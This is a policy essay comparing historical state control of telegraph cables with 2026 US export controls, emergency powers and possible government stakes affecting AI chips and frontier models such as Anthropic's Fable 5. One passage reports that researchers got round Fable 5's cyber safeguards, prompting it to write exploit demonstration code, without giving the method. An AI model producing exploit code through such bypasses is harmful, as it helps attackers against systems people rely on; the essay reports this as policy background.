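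The rule also applies after a chip is sold. If a data centre bought chips for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer, it may need a licence for the change of use, even if it wasn't party to the original export. Operators that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A Malaysian operator doesn't have to obey an American regulator in the way that an American company does, but it will want the next generation of chips, which Washington can refuse it.

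That operator can no longer freely choose to treat its customers equally. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), data centres are expected under the rule to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion, though Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with American headquarters. The same data centre in Johor can therefore face different rules depending on the nationality of its owner and tenants.

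Diplomacy affects the timing of these controls, much as it did in the Azores. Days before the rule appeared, the Treasury Secretary said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump suggested that the delay might have been meant to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. In its announcement, BIS (2026) unusually stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. A data-centre company's licence can depend on relations between the American and Chinese presidents, even if the company's records are perfect.

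### What happened to Moonshot

As a result, Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, within days dropped a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all its overseas computing.

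That is a forecast for a complete cut-off, and the company has an interest in how people see the curbs. OpenAI and Anthropic have also slowed Chinese developers by getting better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The Business Times reports that this had already delayed the next flagship model of Z.AI, another Chinese developer, before the new rule threatened to push it into 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that in July a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling American models and using banned chips to build Kimi K3. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If much of the delay comes from better defences against distillation, the chip rule is responsible for less of it.

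### The order to restrict Fable 5

Chip controls restrict an AI developer's supplies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and required a licence for the use of a finished model.

Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence for any foreign national's access and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's report.

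The order covered foreigners inside the United States because export law has long treated releasing controlled technology to a foreign national, even on US soil, as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order extended to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, but its other models stayed available.

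The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS inform a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. These notices are called "is-informed" letters, and the department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. They take effect without a public rule, so a company may have no warning that a product is about to be controlled.

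Applying such a letter to a hosted model was new. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. A chip sold abroad leaves the country, but when somebody in Paris sends a question to a hosted model, the weights stay where they are and only the answer travels. Whether the developer has then exported anything is unsettled, according to the Harvard Law Review. The government can argue that a strong enough model helps a hostile hacker as much as controlled software would. But if every answer is an export, Washington can decide which foreigners may use any online service it considers sensitive enough.

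Members of Congress also asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the Act sets out for emerging technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

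### How the restriction ended

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. If Anthropic is right, the order kept foreigners from using Fable 5 for something they could already do with a Chinese model.

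Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the danger, and the government never published its evidence. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions anonymous reports that officials feared a China-linked group would use the method to reach Mythos. That would be a better reason for urgency than a few known bugs, but nobody has confirmed the reports.

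On 26 June Lutnick eased the order by allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations without a licence. His letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, and users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

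In return, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to report serious misuse to officials, let them see its threat reports before publication, and set aside staff and computing power for government research. It had already trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but refused harmless requests more often. Anthropic presents much of this as an extension of earlier voluntary work. The Next Web describes the terms as what Anthropic had to accept to get back online, and says Lutnick dropped the licence requirement in exchange for commitments on security.

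These commitments weaken any claim to company neutrality more than the eighteen-day shutdown did. The shutdown affected Americans and foreigners alike, whereas the commitments give Washington an early look at the most capable models and notice of how people misuse them. Anthropic did not make the same commitments to every government, though Britain's AI Security Institute had also tested Fable's safeguards before release. A developer has good safety reasons to let a competent government test a dangerous model, but a foreign ministry that uses the model might still wonder what else its supplier tells Washington.

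The order ended in a similar way to the Miami refusal. Western Union won its case but still had to wait for a licence. Anthropic disputed the government's reasoning but complied at once and negotiated, so no court decided whether the letter was lawful. Going to court takes months, a long time to leave a leading product switched off. A government with weak legal authority can get much of what it wants if the company cannot wait.

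### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out a general theory of this sort of power in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argued that global trade and communications tend to concentrate power, although many people had expected mutual dependence to scatter it. In their account, networks tend to grow unevenly because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections. A few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic, and the states with authority over those hubs gain power over everyone who relies on them.

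Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use a network hub. It can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut an opponent off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Both require legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that are able and willing to use that authority. One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system most international banks use. American officials obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist money after 2001, and Western governments had the company disconnect Iranian banks in 2012. Farrell and Newman found that the United States had become very good at watching people on the internet but lacked the institutions to cut them off.

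The theory explains Washington's anger in 1920 better than it explains Washington's success. British companies were the hub of the world's cables, and Colby's complaint that one of them delayed American messages and disclosed their contents comes close to describing both effects. Miami was only the end of a line, but the American government had power there because Western Union wanted American customers. Brazil had used the same power to grant a monopoly, and Argentina could use it to delay the bargain. Landing licences let every coastal state veto cables on its own coast, whether or not it was central to the network.

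The condition about institutions holds only in part. The judges agreed that the President lacked the authority to stop the cable, but the Navy stopped it, and Congress supplied the authority in the 1921 Act before the courts could restore the company's rights. Washington could use its power without the Act, but needed it to make that power last.

Chips fit the theory much more closely. One American company dominates the supply of AI chips, data centres across Asia depend on it, and a statute lets Commerce change the rules without advance notice or comment. The rules have both effects, since the November rule denies computing power to Chinese developers above a threshold, and the duty to identify customers should give the United States a better idea of who is training what, and where.

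Fable 5 is a weaker case because it was one of several leading models. Foreign customers could turn to Anthropic's older models, other American developers or Chinese ones, so the order may have hurt Anthropic's own shareholders most. Washington would have to restrict the leading American developers together to make American models a chokepoint, and even then customers who could do the same work with a Chinese model would lose little.

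### Driving customers to a rival

The main objection to such controls is that each use encourages customers to buy elsewhere, which they can do because Chinese models are available. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that each extension of American leverage over model releases makes open-source models more attractive, especially Chinese ones, because people see them as less exposed to sudden decisions in Washington. Chinese models are not free of state control either, since China has proposed export licences of its own. The Next Web reports that several outlets attributed the quick end of the Fable order to worries about foreign rivals, though officials did not give that as the reason.

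Farrell and Newman expected states that feared a hub to try to build a way round it. How quickly customers can leave depends on what the state is withholding. A landing licence controls access to a country's own people, and no rival could offer Western Union a route to customers in Florida that avoided the American coast. An export licence controls access to a product, which a competitor can learn to make. Export controls are therefore powerful while the state's producers keep their lead, but they give everyone subject to them a reason to shorten it.

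Working around chip controls is slow, and Moonshot's forecast suggests that its existing alternatives would not fill the gap. Chinese developers are also learning to do more with less computing power. Z.AI says that a new design lets its latest model, with 750 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), match models three or four times the size. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been approaching American clients to replace the Chinese ones. In the short run, the rule may tie those operators more closely to the United States as well as keep China out.

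Switching is easier with AI models, but customers may not look abroad first. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that used Fable 5 and to prepare for controls on other frontier models. As the substitute, it named Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, which Commerce could have withdrawn just as quickly with a second letter.

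## Emergency control and state ownership of telegraph companies

A government could keep a telegraph company off its coast by refusing a landing licence. Once a cable was working, the government sometimes wanted more control, such as the power to stop certain telegrams or run the office itself. The British government did not have such power automatically, as the Law Officers had advised in May 1898, so ministers could do only what a statute, a licence or a contract allowed.

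### Barbados, May 1898

The governor of Barbados had to act before any of this advice reached him. A Spanish warship put into Bridgetown on 2 May. After exchanging telegrams with the Colonial Office, the governor used a local Act of 1890 on the West India and Panama Telegraph Company to censor its cable office, with the company's own clerk as censor. The governor blocked a coded telegram from the American consul to Washington after finding that it reported the arrival of a Spanish troopship. The Spanish consul wanted to send two telegrams, one to the minister in Madrid and one to friends of the ship's commander, but decided against it after learning that the governor would read them.

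The censorship applied equally to both sides, though it deprived the Americans of a piece of military news. The Law Officers objected that a visit from a belligerent's warship was not enough to justify censorship, and that apart from the local Act the governor had no authority over the cable. In their view, his proper remedy was against the captain, whom he could have kept out of the telegraph office if necessary.

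On 17 May the Colonial Office sent all its governors a similar rule. A war between two other countries did not by itself entitle a governor to censor a cable company or take over its lines, and a governor who thought he had special reasons to do so should ask London first. In a paper written for the Law Officers soon after the war and held in the Public Record Office, officials concluded that Britain should find out what powers it did have.

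### The weekly warrant

The most important was section 52 of the Telegraph Act 1863, which set out an emergency procedure.

To use the power, a Secretary of State, one of the senior ministers, first had to form the opinion that an emergency had arisen in which it was "expedient for the public service" for the government to control the company's messages. The section did not define an emergency or require anyone else to agree that there was one. Officials generally took the word to mean a war or civil disturbance that directly affected some part of the Empire. The Law Officers thought it might also cover a case where Britain was neutral but one belligerent would treat the other's use of a British cable as an act of war.

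The minister then signed one of two kinds of warrant. The first ordered officials to take possession of all or part of the company's works and use them for government business, with as much ordinary service for the public as the minister saw fit. The second left the company in possession but gave people chosen by the minister control of all or some of its messages, so the government could censor messages without seizing the works.

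Each warrant lasted one week, but the minister could sign another every week for as long as he thought the emergency continued, so the Act set no final limit on how long control could last. The need for weekly renewal at least prevented a government from keeping a company through inertia.

The Treasury had to compensate the company for lost profits, using money voted by Parliament. If the two sides could not agree on a sum, they went to arbitration.

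At first the section covered only companies whose own Act of Parliament authorized them to build telegraphs. An 1866 amendment extended it to every incorporated telegraph company.

### Emergency clauses in licences and contracts

The government also put emergency clauses in landing licences, colonial laws and Treasury contracts subsidizing cables. These clauses let it take control of a company's works in an emergency. Their wording varied a good deal, which mattered to the companies.

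Western Union accepted a clause in its British landing licence that followed section 52 closely. A Secretary of State decided whether there was an emergency and issued warrants that lasted a week at a time. He could take only the works inside the United Kingdom, not the American end of the line. The clause gave Western Union better financial terms than the Act. The company could recover its damages, costs and expenses as well as lost profits, and the government had to honour the company's obligations and protect it against claims, presumably from customers whose telegrams had been lost.

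The 1879 contract for the South African cable gave the government much broader powers. In "war, rebellion, or other emergency" Britain, or any colony it authorized, could take the line's cables, stations, offices and apparatus and keep them for as long as it thought necessary, without renewing a warrant. The clause also covered works outside British soil. The companies had to "do all in their power" to help, and could claim reasonable compensation for all their losses, with arbitration if necessary. They probably accepted harder terms than Western Union did because they were taking public money.

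Governments considered what a company might gain from a war as well as what it might lose. A Jamaican law of 1898 let the governor take over the Direct West India company's line, but barred the company from claiming any increase in receipts while the line was in government hands, so extra wartime traffic would benefit the colony.

British terms prevented telegraph companies from giving every government along a cable route the same emergency rights over its own stretch. Scientific American Supplement's *The Neutral Use Of Cables* quotes conditions that English companies printed on their lists of charges. Imperial government telegrams took priority on demand, no station could employ foreigners, and the lines must not pass through an office under a foreign government's control. In a war, the British government could occupy the stations on its territory and work the cable with its own staff.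 Because the conditions were printed with the prices, foreign governments could see that the company would side with Britain.

Some companies delayed accepting such terms. When the Eastern Telegraph Company applied to lay two cables from Cornwall to Gibraltar, the Post Office's solicitor drafted a clause requiring it to follow official directions about belligerents' messages in any war, including one in which Britain was neutral. The company got its licence without the clause, but promised to accept it later if the government wished. Officials doubted they needed the clause. Britain had the widest commerce and a powerful navy, so they thought it gained most when cables on neutral territory stayed free.

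Other companies had landed cables in the colonies with no formal licence, which left them with little protection. The Law Officers' *Legal Position of Cable Companies who had Landed Cables in Certain Colonies* (1903) records the Colonial Office's view that a company with only permission, and no contract, had "a mere licence revocable at will". Such companies may not have been bound by an emergency clause, but on this view the government hardly needed one, because it could order their cables removed.

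### Constructive possession in New York

The United States tried a lighter form of control in April 1898. On 23 April the Navy took over the cable office at Key West, Florida, on the route to Cuba. Two days later, on the President's orders, the army's Chief Signal Officer, General Adolphus Greely, took "constructive" possession of the seven cable systems that ended in New York. This meant that the law treated the army as holding them, although it had not physically moved in. (EBSCO's *Censorship and the Spanish-American War* (2023) counts six companies.)

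The president of each company signed a written undertaking to follow Greely's directions. Assistants in each office swore to obey a military censor, who could suppress messages, collect information from them and give government telegrams priority. Otherwise the companies served their customers as in peacetime. The legal basis was rather vague. The British officials who studied the episode found two different descriptions of the statute behind it, one of which said it covered only military telegraph lines.

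Nobody seems to have tested the point, because the companies cooperated. Under constructive possession, the army got censorship without finding its own operators, and the companies kept their offices and revenue. The British paper suggested that Britain could do the same under its emergency clauses.

Foreign companies also accepted American control where they needed American permission. The French company that repaired its cut cables at the Americans' request operated the line between Cuba and Haiti under American censorship, and bypassed an office in Haiti to speed up the American army's messages. During the campaign it was neutral only in the sense that it obeyed whichever army held the station, with a Spanish censor in its office at Santiago and an American one at Playa del Este. Greely praised it for trying to "fulfil its obligations as a neutral Corporation", and in the same report took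 its compliance as a sign that it appreciated American hospitality.

### The American takeover of 1918

Twenty years later, the United States went much further when a joint resolution of Congress on 16 July 1918 let the President take over any telegraph, telephone, marine cable or radio system whenever he thought it necessary for national security or defence. His control would end when the peace treaty took effect. He would also set the compensation, and owners who thought it too low would receive 75% of it and could sue for more.

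President Woodrow Wilson took possession of every telegraph and telephone system in the United States from midnight on 31 July 1918, more than a year after the country entered the First World War, and gave control to the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson. The government had already taken over the railways, which relied on the telegraph, but Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010), a blog history with full notes, finds no specific military need that clearly justified taking all the telephones too. The Post Office had been asking for a public monopoly since before the war, and the war gave supporters of the idea an opportunity. A 1913 report prepared under the Postmaster General's direction had recommended a monopoly over telegraph, telephone and radio, and over any later means of sending information.

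The government had no organization that could run about 53,000 telephone companies, so the managers stayed. Burleson told them to carry on as before and pay their usual dividends. A government that seized an AI developer would have the same difficulty, because it would need the researchers and engineers who understood the models, and they could resign.

Shareholders did well under federal control. Within about a month of the takeover, Burleson approved a nationwide charge for connecting a telephone, which the Bell System, the largest telephone group, had wanted for years but could have introduced only state by state. He later raised long-distance rates by about 20% and Bell's local revenue by about 14%, though prices in general were rising by about 17% a year, so some of this only offset inflation. The government also paid Bell $9.2 million for its deficits during the period, equal to 13%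 of its other income in 1919, and set aside $5.2 million for other companies.

### The cables change hands after the armistice

The US government took control of the cables last, under Wilson's proclamation of 2 November 1918. The proclamation covered only systems owned or controlled by companies organized under American law, so it did not apply to a British company with a station in New York. In this case the home state's claim followed the company's nationality rather than the location of its equipment.

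Burleson took over the lines on 16 November, five days after the armistice. In December he put Newcomb Carlton, the president of Western Union, in charge of all the American cables. He also barred Clarence Mackay, who ran the rival Commercial Cable Company, from any part in managing them. Burleson had called Mackay's business a "parasite". Emergency control had put one competitor in charge of another, a situation that none of the British clauses was written to address.

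Many of the cables also came ashore in Britain or Canada. Dominion's *Cable Control* (1918) reports that, according to officials of one company, the British government asked the company not to make the changes Burleson had ordered until Britain had approved them.

Mackay's companies sued, represented by lawyers including Charles Evans Hughes, who as Secretary of State would later hold up the Miami cable licence. They argued that the seizure was unnecessary because the fighting was over and they were already giving the best service their cables could provide. In *Commercial Cable Co. v. Same*, Judge Learned Hand (1919) accepted that this would be a good case if a court could hear it, but held that no court could, because Congress had left the question of necessity to the President. The war would legally continue until a peace treaty ended it, and a President negotiating that treaty might need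 fast and secret communications with any part of the world.

The Supreme Court took much the same view of the telephones that June. In *Dakota Central Telephone Company et al. v. State of South Dakota* (1919), it held that the takeover was within Congress's war power and that judges could not examine the President's reasons and motives. It never decided that question for the cables, because the government returned the lines while the Court was considering Mackay's appeal. Chief Justice White (1919), in *Commercial Cable Co. v. Burleson*, noted that the companies had also received all the revenue from the period of control and were satisfied with the money. They still wanted a ruling because they feared that the government might take the cables again, but the Court dismissed the case as moot and set aside Hand's judgment.

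Burleson had hoped the government would keep the wires permanently. In late November 1918 he drafted a statement for Wilson asking Congress to buy the telegraph and telephone companies (Burleson, 1918, in *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*). He estimated Western Union's property at no more than $155 million and the Bell System's at about $1.2 billion, and argued that the government could borrow so much more cheaply than the companies that the savings would pay for the whole purchase in about 25 years. He also pointed to an Act of 1866. By accepting its provisions, the telegraph companies had given the government an option to buy their property at an appraised value. Unlike Britain in 1868, the United States never used its option.

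By the middle of 1919 the public had turned against the arrangement. People blamed Burleson for the higher rates, and unions hated his labour policy. Telegraph companies at first refused to carry a New York World article that attacked him, which fed fears of censorship. The government had expected to keep control for at least three years, but Burleson ordered the return of the cables at the end of April, and the telegraphs and telephones went back to their owners on 1 August.

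The power in the 1918 resolution expired with the war. A later congressional report, *Powers of President*, argued for a lasting power over wire communications because there were too many companies to negotiate with in an emergency. Congress added this power to the Communications Act in January 1942. It applies during war or a threat of war, and the government must pay the owners just compensation.

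### Merger and nationalization in Britain

Britain moved more slowly toward state ownership of its overseas cables, and competition from radio did more to start the process than war did. In the late 1920s the Post Office opened shortwave links to the dominions that were much cheaper than cables, and the cable companies quickly lost traffic. In 1928 a conference of the Empire's governments recommended putting cables and radio under one company, and Imperial and International Communications began work in 1929. Grace's Guide's *Eastern Telegraph Co* lists the Eastern, Western and Eastern Extension companies and Marconi's Wireless Telegraph Company among the businesses merged into it, along with interests in eighteen others.

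The government pushed hard for this merger, but the cable companies had good reason to accept it. Their shareholders exchanged their holdings for shares in the new group, in which the cable side had a small majority over Marconi. The group also leased the Post Office's radio stations, which gave the cable owners a share in the radio business that was ruining them. In exchange, the group had to consult a committee of the governments about its charges and spend half of any profit above an agreed level on reducing them. The Depression left it with little profit to share. It took the name Cable and Wireless in 1934. Four years later the British government transferred ownership of the radio stations to the company in return for 2.6 million of its 30 million shares.

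Pressure from the dominions was a major reason for full nationalization. They did not want a private company in London controlling their links to the rest of the world. A Commonwealth conference in 1945 recommended that each government own its overseas telecommunications. Britain's new Labour government agreed, and on 1 January 1947 the Treasury took over the shares it did not already hold and compensated the owners.

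The American takeover had depended on a wartime resolution with an expiry date and on an unpopular Postmaster General. The British government's shareholding in Cable and Wireless had no expiry date, and the company carried on under the same name, so few customers had much reason to object. The government kept its shares until the 1980s, when it sold them in stages.

Public ownership also split up Cable and Wireless. Australia, Canada and India each took over its operations on their own territory, and in 1950 the Post Office absorbed those in Britain. The company kept its business elsewhere, including in many British colonies. Customers in those places now relied on a company owned entirely by the British state.

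## Compelled supply and state ownership of AI developers in the United States

The resolution that let the American government run the telegraphs in 1918 expired with the war, and the power over wire communications that Congress created in 1942 is a poor fit for AI developers. A legal analysis in Lawfare listed the statutes a President might use to make AI companies submit their models for testing. It quickly dismissed the Communications Act and the main law on economic emergencies, leaving the Defense Production Act (DPA).

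Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to steer metal and factories towards arms production. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress has renewed it at least 53 times. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that Presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence until the Act became a general way of subsidizing industries they favour.

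### What the Defense Production Act allows

Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the President order a company to fill the government's contracts before anyone else's. Federal agencies use this power regularly, including for software, according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, 2026). An AI developer under such an order would answer the government's requests first but would still sell the government the same model it sells everyone else. English cable companies accepted a similar rule that gave Imperial government telegrams priority.

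The President can also make a company accept a contract it does not want. Another power, allocation, lets him decide who gets particular goods, services or facilities, and on what terms, if he thinks national defence calls for it. In the Korean War the government used allocation to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's appeals court, who found that the government had barely used the power since.

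One exception, during the coronavirus pandemic, shows what allocation could mean for customers abroad. In April 2020 President Trump invoked the Act against 3M, a leading maker of medical masks, and officials asked the company to stop exporting American-made masks to Canada and Latin America. 3M objected that hospitals there depended on it and that other countries would probably retaliate. A few days later the two sides agreed that 3M would import masks from its factories in China and could keep supplying Canada and Latin America. An order to an AI developer to keep its computing power for American users would follow the same logic.

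Before the President controls the distribution of a material to civilian buyers, he must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026). A developer could argue that its model is not scarce, because copying it costs almost nothing. The government could more easily claim a share of the chips that run the model, because those are scarce.

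Other parts of the Act let the President demand information and support production with loans, purchases and subsidies. In a 2023 order, President Biden used the information power to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. A brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, called parts of the order a "significant overreach", because earlier Presidents had used the Act for physical shortages. The Trump administration later rescinded the order.

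Congress let Title II of the Act, which allowed the President to seize property, expire in 1953. President Truman had not relied on it when he seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike. His lawyers told the Supreme Court that the Act's procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming", and the Court ruled that he could not take the mills without authority from Congress. A President who wanted to own an AI developer today would probably have to buy it or ask Congress for a new law.

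The rest of the Act may lapse too. Congress last extended it in a stopgap budget law that runs until 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division A*). During a lapse, agencies can't issue new priority contracts, though they can arguably still place orders under existing ones (Haynes Boone, *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*). In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031 and limit the priority power to declared emergencies, but the President can declare a national emergency himself.

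Trump said in September that existing laws, including this one, already gave the government enough power to rein in AI. In *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026), experts warn that nobody has tested such laws on frontier models.

### Supplying a model without its limits

In February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Act on Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He did not make clear what he would order the company to do. Rozenshtein points out that the government might want either the existing model without the restrictions in Anthropic's contract, or a model retrained to have fewer restrictions of its own.

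If the government wanted the existing model, it could argue that it was asking for nothing new, because the weights and capabilities would stay the same and only the terms of sale would change. The Act expressly lets the President allocate services on "conditions" he chooses. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service. It sells Claude to no one without them, so the government would be demanding a product that does not exist.

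The regulations under the Act give Anthropic some support, because a company may normally refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who rejects its regular terms. But the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees, but thinks the breadth of the allocation clause slightly favours the government.

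Courts might still object to the breadth of the claim. Under the "major questions" doctrine, judges are sceptical when the executive claims sweeping powers from vague wording, and the Supreme Court recently relied on it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government would answer that, whatever Congress intended in other laws, it plainly meant the DPA to direct private industry.

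Before an order of this kind, Anthropic could say that it refused those uses to every army in the world. Afterward, the US military would have a model without the limits that still applied to everyone else. The company could restore equal treatment by lifting the limits for all armies, but hardly anyone worried about autonomous weapons would welcome that.

### Retraining a model

Dropping the contract terms might not give the Pentagon what it wanted, because the developer's training can also make a model refuse requests. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, describes a hypothetical case in which the military gets the latest Claude on its own terms but finds that the model will not help choose targets or sort intercepted emails. The military then orders the company to train the refusals out.

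The developer has the better argument here, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some federal agencies believe the Act lets them order products that a company does not ordinarily make. Baker thinks Congress would have needed to say so clearly, and it did not. The government can point to the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology, but it would also have to specify what it was ordering. As jhallard points out, nobody fully understands how a model's safety training relates to its abilities, so a contract for the same model without the refusals would be hard to write.

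The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In a New York case, separate from the San Bernardino one, a magistrate judge refused the request, saying that the government wanted authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The government had relied on the All Writs Act, an old procedural statute. The Defense Production Act would give it a stronger legal basis, since Congress wrote that law to compel production.

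An order to retrain a model also raises a free speech question, because if a developer's training choices are expression, the order may force the company to express views it rejects. In 2024 the Supreme Court accepted that some automated selection of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends.

Rozenshtein expects a developer would comply under protest, because refusing is a crime, and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which can take only days. The government may not need to win the case, because Baker observes that a possible legal power is sometimes enough to get a company to agree. Anthropic's quick compliance with the Fable 5 order in June fits this, although that order rested on export law. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, Senators Elizabeth Warren and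 Andy Kim objected to Hegseth's threat, saying Congress meant the Act for emergencies and national security.

Retraining would harm foreign customers less directly than an order to cut them off, because the developer could build a separate version for the Pentagon and leave theirs unchanged. But a ministry can't check which version of a hosted model it is using. Once customers know that Washington can order changes to a model, they have to rely on the developer's word that theirs hasn't been changed.

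### From testing to approved customers

The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will move from ordinary regulation towards these compulsory orders in stages. Officials would first learn what developers are building, then gain a say over who may use it, and then direct part of the companies' capacity towards classified work. They would consider seizing a company only if all these steps failed or a crisis occurred.

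Reporting on training runs and security does little harm to foreign customers, because the reports cover the developer's plans and not customers' data. It may reassure them if it pushes the developer to protect its model weights better.

Government testing of models before release is more awkward. In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order that gave the government up to 90 days to examine a frontier model before release. He postponed it a few hours before the announcement, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and that it might hold American companies back against China, CyberScoop reported. The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days (Michigan Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026).

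The June order sets up a classified process for measuring what a model can do in cyber operations, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The results determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers then choose whether to give the government early access, and the order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026)).

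A foreign government might still dislike the arrangement, because American agencies would have the model for up to a month before defenders elsewhere could use it, and a model that finds software flaws can find them in software used in any country. The Cairo Review mentions reports that the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence agency, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A friendly government that runs the same software could reasonably ask to see such a model when American agencies do.

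The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 ten days after the voluntary scheme began. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House had begun deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had picked the early users of their strongest cybersecurity models themselves. A White House official denied that the White House gave approvals for private companies' releases.

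By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) had called the result a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published its framework for new models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

The secrecy probably does more damage abroad than the testing does. A foreign ministry can plan around a published rule, even a strict one, but not around a list that the White House keeps secret. Cable companies, for example, could read the emergency clause in a landing licence before they laid a cable. If the framework does bar sharing with foreign governments, a developer could not give British or Japanese testers the same access as American ones, even if it wanted to.

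In the next stage, directed capacity, the government would direct how developers use their capacity, and foreign customers would be served last. The Defense Production Act (DPA) already allows much of this. A developer that built classified versions of its models and relied on the government for priority access to chips and electricity would also have more to lose by refusing the government's next request.

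### Shares in the developers

On 5 June 2026 Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026), the idea came largely from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested it to the administration in early 2025. Under the proposal, OpenAI would give the government free shares, which would go into a "Public Wealth Fund" that might one day pay returns to citizens.

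Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take half of each of the three companies. His supporters and Trump's could agree that the public should share in the industry's profits because publicly funded research and government policy had helped to create it. Ownership would also give officials some influence over how companies used their strongest systems. Critics answered that the government would be regulating companies whose share prices it wanted to rise, and that smaller rivals would not have the same government backing.

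Accounts of Anthropic's position differ. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) cites reports that officials had held preliminary discussions with companies including Anthropic. Tech Times cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Anthropic was not in talks about giving up equity. Both could be true if officials raised the idea and Anthropic did not pursue it.

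The government already had a precedent in Intel, the chip maker. In August 2025 it converted grants it had promised the company into a stake of about 10%. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Intel then warned investors that having Washington as a large shareholder could expose the company to subsidy laws and other restrictions abroad, where it made 76% of its sales.

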